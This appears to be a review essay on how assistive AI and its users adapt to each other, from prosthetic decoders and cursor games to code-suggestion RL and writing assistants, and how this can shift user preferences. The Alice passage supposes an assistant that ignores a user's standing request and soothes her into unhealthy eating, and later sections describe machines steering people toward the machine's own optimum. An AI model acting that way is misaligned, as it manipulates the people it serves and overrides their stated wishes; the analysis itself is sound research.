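# Mutual Adaptation Between Users and Assistive AI as a Source of Preference Drift

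## What adapts, and what it means for a preference to drift

Assistive AI is software that helps a person act or choose. It moves prosthetic hands and exoskeletons, turns brain signals into cursor movements, ranks videos, drafts text and completes lines of code. Many of these systems learn from their users, and the users also change as they learn which muscle contraction opens the hand or which request gets a usable answer. Researchers call this mutual adjustment co-adaptation. Preference drift is a change over time in how a user ranks or rates the same options, whatever the cause. Co-adaptation contributes to preference drift when a system built to satisfy its user's preferences also helps change them, so that the system's target moves partly in response to its own behavior.

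*Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) notes that researchers use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably, and use the prefix to mean both "collaborative" and "mutual". About 84% of the papers it classified described adaptation by both the human and the agent, and about 6% described adaptation by only one of them. The label alone therefore does not show that the user changed, let alone what changed about them.

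### Two loops

Nowak, Bongers and colleagues (2023), in *Simultaneous assessment and training of an upper-limb amputee*, followed one man through 31 sessions over 13 months as he learned to use a multi-fingered prosthetic hand. Eight electrodes around his forearm recorded his muscles' electrical activity. A decoder, the algorithm that turns muscle or brain signals into device commands, converted the readings into a position for each finger. When control became unstable, he held the intended grip for a few seconds in the posture where it had failed, and the software refitted its weights to include the new recording. It kept only the latest five repetitions of each grip, on the assumption that his signals would change and improve, making older recordings obsolete. Meanwhile, he could see how the hand moved and was learning to contract his muscles in ways the decoder could tell apart.

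In this case, the software changed only when someone asked for an update. The decoder in the cursor-control experiment of *Federated Learning in Offline and Online EMG Decoding* (2025) instead updates continuously, so users change their motor strategy in response to its performance while it adapts to their changing signals.

*Promptile* (2026) describes a personal assistant that runs a similar loop through a different channel, the user's instructions to a language model. The assistant stores fragments of past instructions and suggests them again when they seem to fit. It logs whether the user accepts, rejects, replaces or rewrites each fragment. It then prioritizes rewritten versions in similar contexts and lowers the priority of fragments the user keeps removing.

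Other assistants pool this signal across users, so each person adapts to a model that is adapting mostly to everyone else. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a code editor's model that predicts a programmer's next edit and learns from which predictions people accept. The model handled over 400 million requests a day, and releasing a new version and collecting data on it took 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, extended the method to an agent that carries out longer coding tasks, releasing a new version as often as every five hours.

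When people adapt to an AI assistant, the change is harder to see than a muscle contraction. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written a short opinion piece with an AI that offered suggestions as they typed, and analysed logs from 1,291 such sessions. Reading and judging suggestions became a central part of the work. Writers often saw a suggestion before they had finished thinking, then elaborated on its idea, and they felt in full control because they could always edit the text. The researchers had deliberately given the assistant a fixed opinion about social media, and it did not learn from the writers, so the study covers only the user's side of mutual adaptation.

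The man with the prosthesis wants to open a jar, and anyone watching can tell whether the hand opened it. But with the assistant, the evidence of what the user wanted is that they accepted a suggestion, and the log looks the same whether or not the suggestion also shaped what they wanted.

### Four things that can change

A user's record may look different after six months for at least four reasons. Each calls for its own test.

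| What changes | What it is | A test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| The body's signals | What the sensors record for the same intended movement | Refit the decoder on fresh recordings and allow no practice. If performance returns at once, the signals had moved. |
| Skill | How well the user can carry out an intention with the device | Keep the decoder and the sensor placement fixed, check that the signals are stable, and repeat the same task. A gain is skill. |
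| Settled behaviour | What the user routinely does, given what is easy and available | Make the alternatives equally easy. If the routine dissolves, it rested on convenience. |
| Preference | How the user ranks or rates the same options | Offer the same options again, in the same format, at equal skill and effort. A new ranking is drift. |

A user's signals can change even when nothing in their mind has. Bending the elbow or raising the arm may make a decoder detect the wrong grip. Decoders that use recordings from the skin also need frequent recalibration, so Lee, Cubillos and colleagues (2026), in *Longevity of continuous prosthetic finger control using implanted electromyographic signals without recalibration*, tested implanted electrodes in one monkey and one amputee for several months with the decoder's parameters fixed. According to *Closed-Loop Neuroprosthetics*, drift is inevitable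 in brain-computer interfaces, and the decoded signals differ once the user gets live feedback.

Skill is separate, and it can even move in the opposite direction. Late in the prosthesis study, the measured separation between the man's muscle patterns got worse while his task times and satisfaction improved. Nowak and colleagues suspect that the updates, recorded in awkward postures, had spread the data out. Better evidence of skill came in session 24, when an experimenter retrained the whole system by mistake and performance did not visibly suffer. This suggests the man had learned to produce good signals consistently and did not depend on one lucky set of training data. This evidence comes from one person, but group studies have addressed the same question. *Effect of User Practice on Prosthetic Finger Control* (Krasoulis, Vijayakumar and Nazarpour, 2019) examined short-term practice effects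 in ten able-bodied people and two amputees.

The same man's record shows how behaviour can mislead about preference. The experimenters introduced a precision grasp in session 7 and withdrew it from session 11 onwards because he could not reliably produce a precision grasp that was distinct from a power grasp. A log of his grips would show the precision grasp appearing and then disappearing, but that would not be evidence that he had stopped wanting to pick up small objects.

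His satisfaction scores do not establish what he preferred either, because they measure how a task went and do not compare two options. He rated his own performance on a ten-point scale, and 89% of the ratings were above 7.5, including some from the failed precision-grasp phase that the researchers judged overly positive.

The preference test is especially hard to apply to assistants because it requires showing the user the same options at both dates. When the model behind the suggestions changes every few hours, an evaluator would need to store a set of options and reuse it.

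### What the AI maximises

A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes, and designers use it to represent what a user prefers. The worked example that Jackson and colleagues give for the Tab model is about as small as such a rule gets. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the user would accept with probability *p*, showing the suggestion earns on average 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* − 0.25. It therefore pays to show anything with a better than one-in-four chance. (The reward they actually use also takes account of the suggestion's size and of possible follow-on suggestions.)

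A policy is the system's rule for choosing an action. In this case, it determines which suggestion to show, if any, for a given piece of code and cursor position. Training adjusts the policy to raise its average reward. The optimisation horizon is how many future steps the AI counts when it chooses an action. In the small example the horizon is one, because each suggestion is scored on its own. With a horizon of a hundred, a suggestion's score would also include its effect on the next ninety-nine.

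Earlier suggestions may have raised or lowered the *p* in the formula, so it may not be a fact about the user alone. The reward is the same either way. The published results can be explained without such an effect. The retrained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), as one would expect if the model had stopped making bad suggestions.

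In general form, the usual objective is to maximise the expected value of

Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁), summed from *t* = 0 to *H* − 1,

where *s* is the situation, *a* the AI's action and *H* the horizon. The situation and the action carry a time index. The reward function *R* does not: the same scoring rule applies on the first day and the last. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that existing alignment techniques share this assumption of fixed preferences, and they propose a model in which the reward function can change and the AI can influence it. Economists lean on something similar. Predicting future choices from preferences estimated on past ones works only if patterns of choice stay stable, an assumption that Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2023), in *Does choice change preferences?*, call implicit and rarely discussed.

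### Preferences that form during choice

Decades of psychological research cast doubt on the idea that people have fixed preferences. Stated preferences can change with the form of the question, even when no time has passed. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, recounts an experiment in a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24. The other offered a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. Yet of those who chose the safer bet, 87% then set a higher selling price on the riskier one. Setting a price draws attention to the amount to be won, while choosing draws it to the odds. Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering rather than report one they already have. These reversals did disappear in experimental markets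 with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Still, an evaluator who switches from star ratings to pairwise choices can produce an apparent drift by that change alone.

Constructed preferences may not last. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked students to rate the desirability and importance of job features such as commuting time and office type, choose between two imaginary job offers, then rate the features again. Ratings shifted in favour of the job each student was choosing. Desirability ratings were back at baseline a week later in a group of 28, and in a second experiment with 82 students, the shift was fading within 15 minutes. Importance ratings recovered less fully. The weight students gave to their chosen job's drawbacks fell from 5.7 to 4.57 on a scale from 0 to 8, and was only 4.75 after a week.

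Researchers disagree more about whether choosing changes preferences for longer. In the classic experiment, people rate some items, choose between two of them, and rate them again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's tends to fall. But ratings are noisy. Someone who rates two items equally and then chooses one probably liked it slightly more all along, so the second rating will tend to show a gap even if nothing has changed. Chen and Risen published this objection in 2010, and Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, complained that researchers kept using the uncorrected design. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 studies that had removed the artefact, with 2,191 participants, and still found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence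 interval 0.32 to 0.49).

Alós-Ferrer and Granic found no such effect with real money. Their participants first chose between a target lottery and one that was plainly better or plainly worse, so chance determined who chose the target and who rejected it. Each participant then made eight choices between a target and a new lottery. Among the 586 people in the main analysis, those who had chosen the targets picked them 6.05 times on average, compared with 6.02 times for those who had rejected them.

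The two results are compatible. The lottery experiment removed any trade-off from the initial choice and used options with stated odds and payoffs, whereas the pooled studies come from a tradition concerned with choices that involve a trade-off. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews this literature to support a proposal to govern how AI shapes preferences over time. It reports that choosing changes preferences mostly when they are weak or uncertain at the start. People may also infer their tastes from their own past behaviour, as *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* argues. In one experiment it cites, experimenters secretly switched jars of jam, and people justified a choice they had never made. Accepting an assistant's suggestion would presumably count as past behaviour too, but this is an extrapolation, since none of these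 experiments involved an assistant that learns.

Preferences can change with no AI present, so drift in an AI user's preferences is not by itself a sign of AI influence. The induced shift is the part of the drift that would not have happened without the AI.

### Alice's two requests

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. A single fixed reward function can represent either request, but not the change from one to the other. If the designers fitted it to Alice's earlier preferences, the assistant refuses, and if they fitted it to her later ones, it orders the food. Either way, they have decided which of her preferences have authority, possibly without noticing.

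Her preferences may not have drifted at all. Kanwal and Tran describe immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and values as layers that coexist and can conflict, and they cite evidence that people plan to wait for a better outcome but change their minds as the choice gets closer. Someone could ask Alice about next week's meals when she is full. If she still wants the healthy ones, her ranking hasn't changed, and the late request is the temptation her first instruction was meant to guard against. If she prefers fast food even then, her preference has changed.

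In a second version of the story, the designers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health led to more satisfaction than continually encouraging good habits. It ignores her original request and supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied. Her new preference may well pass the test, since she ranks the same meals differently while they remain equally easy to order. Alice as she was at the start might still be horrified and call it manipulation.

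Anyone who builds or evaluates such a system has to decide which of a user's successive preferences should guide the AI when the AI helped to produce the later ones. Serving the latest preference would reward the assistant for having changed her, but serving the earliest would hold her to a resolution she might have had good reason to drop, such as having recovered.

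## How a learning device and a learning user shape each other

Brain-computer interfaces raise a simpler version of the problem that Alice's assistant does, because the user's goal, such as keeping a cursor on a target, stays the same. The user and the decoder both learn, and what works best for one depends on what the other has learned so far. Researchers call this the two-learner problem. They have worked out some of its mathematics and tested the results on people, so their work shows how much a machine can shape its user without changing the user's preferences.

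Engineers could avoid the problem by letting only one side learn, but either choice has a drawback. If the decoder never changes, the user has to do all the adjusting. Madduri (2024) notes in the doctoral thesis *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* that users who practice with a fixed decoder can regain control quickly each day, but that learning a new interface can take days. People abandon more than 40% of upper-limb prostheses, partly because the devices are hard to use. If only the decoder changes, it still depends on the signals the user can produce. In a study that Madduri cites, 22% of 168 beginners could not achieve efficient control with an adaptive decoder that read brain activity through the scalp.

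When the device and the user both learn, engineers lose a guarantee they normally rely on. A single learner that makes small improvements until it settles has reached a local optimum, where no further small change would help. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden point out in *The Stability of Human/Machine Learning Dynamics* that this no longer holds when each learner's objective depends on the other's choices. The pair may settle somewhere that suits neither of them, or may never settle.

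Merel, Fox and colleagues (2013), in *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces*, were early to model the user and the decoder as separate agents. They represented the user as an encoder, which turns what the user sees and intends into muscle or brain signals. In their simulations, decoding improved as both agents optimised. Later proposals differed over which should lead. Merel later looked for the decoder that would work best once the user had adapted to it, an approach in which the user follows the decoder. *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces* (De Santis, 2021) has the decoder follow the user. Madduri wanted a model that allowed either, since a decoder might sensibly follow a beginner and later lead them towards a better technique.

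### The equations

Madduri's decoder is a table of weights, *D*, that turns muscle readings into cursor velocity:

*v* = *D**u*, and then *y*(new) = *y*(old) + *v*Δ*t*.

Here *u* is a list of 64 muscle readings, *v* is the cursor's horizontal and vertical velocity, *y* is its position and Δ*t* is the time between screen updates, a sixtieth of a second. The table has two rows of 64 weights. Large weights mean high gain, so a slight contraction moves the cursor a long way.

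The software judges a set of weights by this cost:

*c* = ‖*D**u* − (τ − *y*)/Δ*t*‖² + λ‖*D*‖².

The target's position is τ, so (τ − *y*)/Δ*t* is the velocity that would put the cursor on the target by the next screen update. The first term therefore measures tracking error. The second term, which Madduri calls the decoder's effort, is the sum of the squares of all 128 weights, scaled by λ.

Every 20 seconds or so, the software finds the weights *D*\* that would have minimised the cost over the latest stretch of use. It does not adopt them outright, because the user has been practising with the old weights. It blends the two:

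*D*(new) = α*D*(old) + (1 − α)*D*\*.

To find out when two learners settle, Madduri simplifies the problem to one muscle signal and one direction of movement. The user turns the target τ into a signal *E*τ, and the decoder multiplies that signal by *D* to place the cursor at *DE*τ, where *E* and *D* are single numbers. Both learners try to minimize the tracking error, (τ − *DE*τ)², plus a penalty for effort, which is λ*E*² for the user and λ*D*² for the decoder. In each round, the user adjusts *E* and the decoder adjusts *D*, each in the direction that most reduces its own total. Their step sizes are α*E* and α*D*, where the letter after α is a label, not a multiplier.

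Suppose τ² = 1 and λ = ½. The user stops adjusting when −2*D*(1 − *DE*) + 2λ*E* = 0, and the decoder stops when the same equation holds with *D* and *E* swapped. Apart from the useless solution where both are zero, *E* and *D* both equal √½, or about 0.71, or both equal −√½. In either case *DE* = ½, so the cursor stops halfway to the target, because the penalty for more effort by either side would outweigh the gain in accuracy. With λ = 0.1, the cursor would get 90% of the way.

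Close to the resting point, the user's distance from it is multiplied by 1 − 2α*E* in each round, and the decoder's by 1 − 2α*D*. Both distances shrink only if

max{|1 − 2α*E*|, |1 − 2α*D*|} < 1,

which means that both step sizes must lie between 0 and 1. The table follows one user with a step size of 0.3, and two possible decoders, from a starting distance of 0.1.

| Round | User, α*E* = 0.3 | Decoder, α*D* = 0.6 | Decoder, α*D* = 1.2 |
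|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.040 | −0.020 | −0.140 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.196 |
| 3 | 0.006 | −0.001 | −0.274 |

The pair (0.3, 0.6) is stable. Its factors are 0.4 and −0.2, so the decoder overshoots slightly each time but its error still shrinks. The pair (0.3, 1.2) is unstable, even though the user learns at the same sensible pace, because the decoder's factor is −1.4 and each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to fix.

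Each side's step size can be checked separately only when λ = ½, because a small error by one learner then has no first-order effect on the other's next step. With λ = 0.1 and both step sizes at 0.8, the pair meets the condition above but does not settle. Suppose *E* and *D* are both too high by the same small amount. Each learner's step lowers its value by 1.6 times that amount because of its own error, and by another 1.28 times because the other value is also too high. Both values end up on the opposite side of the resting point, 1.88 times as far away as they started, and the same thing happens in the next round.

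Removing the penalty altogether also makes the outcome unstable. Any pair with *DE* = 1 then tracks perfectly, including a user who contracts twice as hard as necessary paired with a decoder with half the gain, so the pair can drift from one solution to another with nothing to correct it. Madduri concludes that both learners need an effort penalty for a stable outcome.

### Fourteen people and one forearm decoder

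*Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) reports a test of this decoder on 14 people with no known motor disorders. Madduri's thesis describes the experiment at length. Meta Reality Labs Research was among the funders, according to Gillam (2026) in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, which also lists a Meta wristband among the muscle-signal devices already on sale.

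Each participant wore a patch of 64 electrodes on the dominant forearm and tried to keep a cursor on a target that moved unpredictably. Each trial lasted five minutes and began with random decoder weights, so people had little control at first. The decoder was meant to update every 20 seconds, but small timing errors shortened the interval to about 18. Everyone did two blocks of eight trials, and each block covered every combination of two blending rates, two penalties (λ = 100 and λ = 1,000) and two sets of starting weights, in random order.

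Tracking improved within trials, and some of the improvement came from the users. In all 14 people, the relationship between muscle activity and the intended direction of movement changed between the first and last 30 seconds of a trial. Errors at the middle and end of trials were also lower in the second block than in the first. The decoder began every trial from one of the same two starting points, so it carried nothing over between blocks. The lower errors in the second block are therefore good evidence that the participants had become more skilled.

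Error fell by a larger percentage when the decoder adapted slowly (α = 0.75) than when it adapted quickly (α = 0.25; P = 0.0001). Madduri suggests that a slower decoder is less affected by random fluctuations in muscle activity. This does not establish that slower is better in general. In the team's pilot tests of three rates, only 0.25 harmed control, and 0.5 and 0.75 did not differ significantly. Many successful decoders for implanted electrodes adapt quickly, possibly because their users have had more practice and learn at a different rate.

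In the blending rule, α is the share of the old decoder that survives an update, so 0.75 is the slow setting. After three updates, or about a minute, 42% of the starting decoder remains at α = 0.75, and less than 2% at α = 0.25. This α is easy to confuse with α*D* in the convergence condition, which is a step size. A larger α*D* means faster learning, so the 0.75 from the blending rule is not the decoder's learning rate in that condition.

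In the one-signal model, gradient steps can be converted into blends. Near the resting point, with λ = ½, a gradient step moves the decoder a fraction 2α*D* of the way to its best response, and a blend moves it a fraction 1 − α. The slow setting therefore corresponds to α*D* = 0.125 and the fast one to 0.375, and both satisfy the stability condition. The conversion is rough because the experiment uses 64 noisy muscle signals. But it suggests that the experiment supports the model's general warning about fast decoders without testing the stability threshold, since a fast decoder can do worse than a slow one even well inside the region where the equations predict that both learners will settle.

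The team could not observe users' encoders, *E*, directly, so they estimated them. For each 20-second stretch, they fitted the 64 muscle signals to the target's position and velocity and to the cursor's errors in both. Cursor positions rebuilt from the fitted encoders matched the real ones fairly well (average *R*² of 0.72, compared with −0.44 when they shuffled the muscle data in time). It is less clear whether such a fit isolates the user's own contribution. Taken at face value, the estimates show that users changed their encoders less during a trial when the decoder adapted fast. Madduri interprets this to mean that the decoder changed too quickly for people to match it. With the slow decoder, the user and decoder together came closer to the combination that would track the target perfectly.

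Raising the penalty made the decoder's weights smaller, as intended, but it also increased users' estimated effort, measured as the overall size of the encoder, even though nobody had asked them to work harder. Smaller weights mean lower gain, so moving the cursor at the same speed takes more muscle activity. Tracking scores alone would not have shown this extra effort, because raising the penalty made no significant difference to how much tracking improved (P = 0.33).

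Users responded to the change in gain in different ways. On average, the cursor moved faster under the low penalty, so users had not fully offset the higher gain. Some kept about the same speed and used the higher gain to reduce their effort. Others kept up their effort and moved the cursor faster, and a third group did some of both. Madduri sorted users into these groups by eye and suggests that the groups may reflect personal preferences between effort and speed. But the experiment never offered participants that choice directly, and differences in strength or skill could produce the same pattern.

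The starting weights did not affect performance either, though they slightly affected the final combinations of encoder and decoder. Burden, one of the study's senior authors, sees this kind of influence as part of the appeal. Burden told Gillam that an interface used in rehabilitation could draw out muscle activity that is hard to produce through instructions.

### Where two players end up

The effort result depends on the user and the decoder having partly different objectives, and game theory offers ways to predict the outcome. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own action. At a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player leads by choosing an action based on how the other will respond.

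*Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009) had already provided some evidence that movement follows such predictions. Pairs of people who played physical versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game mostly ended up at Nash solutions. When one person played both sides, using two hands, the solutions were cooperative.

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, replaced one of the people with an algorithm. Chasnov and colleagues published the preprint in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. They recruited 20 different people online for each of three experiments. Each participant moved a cursor left or right, which set a number *h* between −1 and 1. The only instruction was to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible. The bar's height depended on *h* and on a second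 number, *m*, which the machine controlled and the participant could not see.

The bar displayed the square root of this cost, which makes small differences easier to see:

*c*H = ½*h*² + (7/30)*m*² − ⅓*hm* + (2/15)*h* − (22/75)*m* + 12/125.

The machine's own cost was

*c*M = ½*m*² + *h*² − *hm*.

The person would do best at *h* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.7, and the machine at *h* = 0 and *m* = 0. Neither controls both numbers, so neither can reach its best values alone.

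At the Nash equilibrium, each player's action is the best response to the other's. For a given *m*, the person's cost is lowest when *h* = ⅓*m* − 2/15. For a given *h*, the machine's cost is lowest when *m* = *h*. Substituting *m* = *h* into the first equation gives *h* = ⅓*h* − 2/15, so *h* = *m* = −0.2.

For the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person leading, suppose the machine always responds with *m* = *h*. Substituting *h* for *m* in the person's cost gives

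*c*H = (2/5)*h*² − (4/25)*h* + 12/125.

This is lowest when (4/5)*h* = 4/25, so *h* = *m* = 0.2. The person ends up on the other side of zero because moving the cursor now moves the machine too. Putting each pair of actions into the two formulas gives the following costs.

| Outcome | *h* | *m* | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
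| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Mutually correct guesses (second experiment) | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the machine continuously adjusted *m* to lower its own cost, at one of seven rates. At a rate of zero, *m* stayed at −0.2 and people settled near *h* = −0.2, the Nash value. At the highest rate, *m* matched *h* almost instantly and people settled near 0.2, the Stackelberg value. At each extreme, the results differed significantly from the other equilibrium but not from the predicted one. The Nash result is a modest test, because the experimenters had fixed the machine at its equilibrium value and the person only had to find the best response.

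People could lead the machine without understanding it. When a person tries a position, watches the bar and then tries another, they measure the combined effect of *h* and the machine's reaction. If the machine reacts quickly enough, the bar is lowest at the Stackelberg point. Chasnov and colleagues reproduced the shift with a simulated person who used this method and moved more slowly than the machine.

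The machine's speed therefore changed where people ended up. In Madduri's model, by contrast, speed affects only whether and how quickly the pair settles, because both sides adapt simultaneously and neither accounts for the other's reaction. Designers who slow a system down to make it stable may also change where the user ends up. What the user sees can also matter, and *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024) examines both factors in a later version of the game.

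The machine in the second experiment built a model of the person. It set its action *m* by the rule *m* = *Lh* plus a constant, where *h* was the person's action, and it changed the constant between trials to see how *h* responded. From this it estimated how strongly the person reacted to *m*, and it chose the best slope *L* given that reaction. People then changed how they reacted, and the process repeated ten times. The process should end where each side's guess about the other's reactions is correct, which game theorists call a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium. The slopes reached their predicted values, but the actions remained measurably different from the prediction.

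This more elaborate machine did worse. At the predicted end point, its cost is more than double its starting value, and the person's cost is lower than at the start. The machine treated the way the person reacted as a fixed trait, but it was partly a response to the machine's own rule.

### Steering someone who responds rationally

The machine in the third experiment did not try to model the person at all. It again used a rule, *m* = *Lh*, starting with *L* = 1, and it searched for the slope that gave it the lowest cost:

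1. The machine keeps the slope fixed for a 20-second trial. The person moves the cursor until the bar is as small as it will go.
2. In the next trial, the machine uses a slightly different slope, and the person finds the best position again.
3. The machine compares its own typical cost in the two trials and works out which direction of change would lower it.
4. It moves the slope in that direction and starts another pair of trials.

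For any slope, the algebra gives the person's best position:

*h* = (22*L* − 10) / (35*L*² − 50*L* + 75).

At *L* = 1, the person's best position is *h* = 0.2, the Stackelberg point. The machine's cost at the person's best position is ½(*L*² − 2*L* + 2)*h*². The bracketed factor equals (*L* − 1)² + 1, which is never zero, so the machine can eliminate its cost only by making *h* = 0 the person's best choice. This happens when 22*L* = 10, or *L* = 5/11. At *L* = 1, a small increase in *L* raises the machine's cost at a rate of 0.06. The machine's update subtracts twice this rate from *L*, so the first step takes the slope *L* from 1 to 0.88. Later steps continue towards 5/11.

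At 5/11, the participant has no reason to leave zero. Moving the cursor slightly to the right directly adds 2/15 per unit to the bar, but it also pulls *m* to the right, which subtracts 22/75 × 5/11 = 2/15 per unit. The two effects cancel for small movements in either direction, and larger movements only add to the bar. A participant who tried the whole range would find that zero was the best position.

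The participants moved from the Stackelberg point to near the machine's optimum. By the end, the difference between their positions and zero narrowly missed significance (P = 0.07), and the average was still 0.7 standard deviations away. The preprint reports 20 participants, but its test statistics fit a sample of about ten better, because *t* should equal the effect size times the square root of the sample size, and the reported *t* of 2.1 is about three times the effect size. Follow-up experiments make the main result more convincing. The machine also reached its optimum when it started with a slope of zero in a further group of 20, with several different optima in a group of 18, and with differently shaped cost functions in another group of 20.

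In every trial, people gave the best response to the rule they faced. They had no way to bargain over the rule, because the machine used each good response to change it. Someone who understood the procedure could in theory have accepted a taller bar for a few trials to push the slope in a better direction. The researchers point out that the machine could then plan around that strategy, and so on indefinitely, but they saw no sign of this escalation. People doing a ten-minute online task for two dollars had little reason to attempt it, and they could not see what the machine was doing.

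Whether the machine harmed the person depends on what it is compared with. The person's cost at the machine's optimum is 0.096, which is 20% higher than with the machine that quickly copied them, but a third lower than with the machine that stayed fixed at −0.2. The machine steered the person whichever comparison is used, but calling that exploitation requires saying what the machine should have done instead.

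The method used in the third experiment also needs very little information. The machine recorded actions and its own resulting cost, changed its rule slightly and kept the changes that lowered that cost. Many assistive robots instead try to infer what the person is trying to minimise. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, for example, describes a robot that assists wrist movements and estimates the person's cost function as they move together. For a representative participant among the 20, the estimate settled in about 20 seconds.

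This steering did not change people's goals. The experimenters gave each participant a cost function to minimise, and it stayed the same from the first trial to the last. Offered a choice of two bars, a participant would have picked the shorter one at the beginning and again at the end. The machine had changed what they had to do to get a short bar, so an analyst who saw in the log that someone had moved from choosing 0.2 to choosing 0 might mistake that for a change of taste. Madduri's participants likewise had the same target-tracking task throughout, but the effort it required changed.

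An AI that recommends videos or drafts messages may be able to change the user's cost function as well as the choices open to them. The search procedure in the third experiment would not distinguish between these two effects, because it follows any change that lowers the machine's cost. That cost can fall just as much when users come to like what the machine supplies as when they run out of better options.

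## Measuring what a user wants while both sides are changing

Researchers have to measure a user's preferences more than once to distinguish a change in what the user wants from a change in what they can get. Exoskeletons and powered prostheses are convenient for this because an engineer can store a setting as a few numbers, such as the strength and timing of a push at the ankle, and have the wearer try exactly the same push a month later.

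Engineers already collect much of the necessary data through human-in-the-loop optimisation, in which a device is tuned during use based on its wearer's measured responses or stated choices. The wearer walks with one setting, that setting is scored, and an algorithm or the wearer picks the next. The methods differ mainly in where the score comes from.

### Breathing masks, comparisons and self-tuning

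Most studies use metabolic cost, the energy a person spends on walking, which researchers estimate from breathing. Breathing responds slowly to a change in effort, so Welker, Voloshina and colleagues (2021), in *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator*, tested each setting for two minutes and extrapolated to the level at which the metabolic cost would settle. When they extended the trials to ten minutes for one participant as a check, the two-minute estimate and the last two minutes of walking gave the same best setting in only half of the rounds.

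Measurement is harder while the wearer is still learning to use the exoskeleton, because walking takes less energy with practice whatever the setting. In a 2021 study by Poggensee and Collins, cited in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), people needed about 109 minutes of walking over several days before more training stopped lowering their metabolic energy use. Until then, a setting tried late has an advantage over one tried early. This affects some algorithms more than others. Bayesian optimisation builds one estimate from every trial, including the clumsy first ones. The evolutionary method that Welker and colleagues used compares the settings within one batch, then drops those scores and draws a new batch based on the best settings. Learning can still affect the comparison within a batch, since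 a batch of eight takes 16 minutes of walking.

Wearers may not want the setting that lets them use the least energy. Young, Gannon and Ferris (2017), in *A Biomechanical Comparison of Proportional Electromyography Control to Biological Torque Control*, had people walk with two hip-exoskeleton controllers. Participants did not necessarily prefer the controller that let them use less energy, and some liked the one that felt nearly the same at every step.

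Paired comparisons avoid the proxy by asking the wearer which of two settings is better. In *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons*, Lee, Shetty and colleagues (2023) tuned four parameters with fewer than 50 comparisons, and their method found settings that wearers preferred to random ones with 88% accuracy. Random settings are easy to beat, so this does not show that the result was any wearer's favourite. Self-tuning goes further by letting wearers adjust the settings themselves.

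| Method | What it assumes about stability | What goes wrong while the wearer is learning |
|---|---|---|
| Metabolic cost | The cost has settled, and it depends on the setting and not on practice | Settings tried later look better than they are |
| Paired comparisons | The same ranking lies behind the first answer and the last | A beginner's answers and a practised wearer's answers merge into one ranking |
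| Self-tuning | The wearer's taste holds still during the search, and they have tried enough to know it | The wearer stops at a setting that suits a beginner |

### Eleven people with a thumbstick

Schäfer and colleagues tested self-tuning on 11 healthy people who had never used an exoskeleton. The device helped swing each thigh backward and forward, with a fixed peak torque of 12 newton-metres. As they walked on a treadmill, participants used a thumbstick to adjust four timings: the two moments when the torque peaked and the two when it changed direction. They stopped when they felt they had found the setting they preferred. This took 10.9 minutes on average, and a typical participant tried about 30 settings for about 19 seconds each.

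The chosen timings differed between people by up to 22.5% of a stride. Metabolic energy use was 16.6% lower than when participants wore the device with its torque set to zero. Allowing for the device's weight, the researchers estimate a 13.1% reduction compared with walking without it. Participants were asked to choose a preferred setting that reduced walking effort, so the reduction is not purely a by-product of preference.

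The researchers then moved each timing away from the preferred value by 4% and 8% of a stride in both directions, and metabolic cost did not change significantly. With only 11 people, they could have missed a small effect, but the result suggests that measuring energy use with a breathing mask could not have identified these preferred timings and would also miss a later shift in them of up to 8% of a stride.

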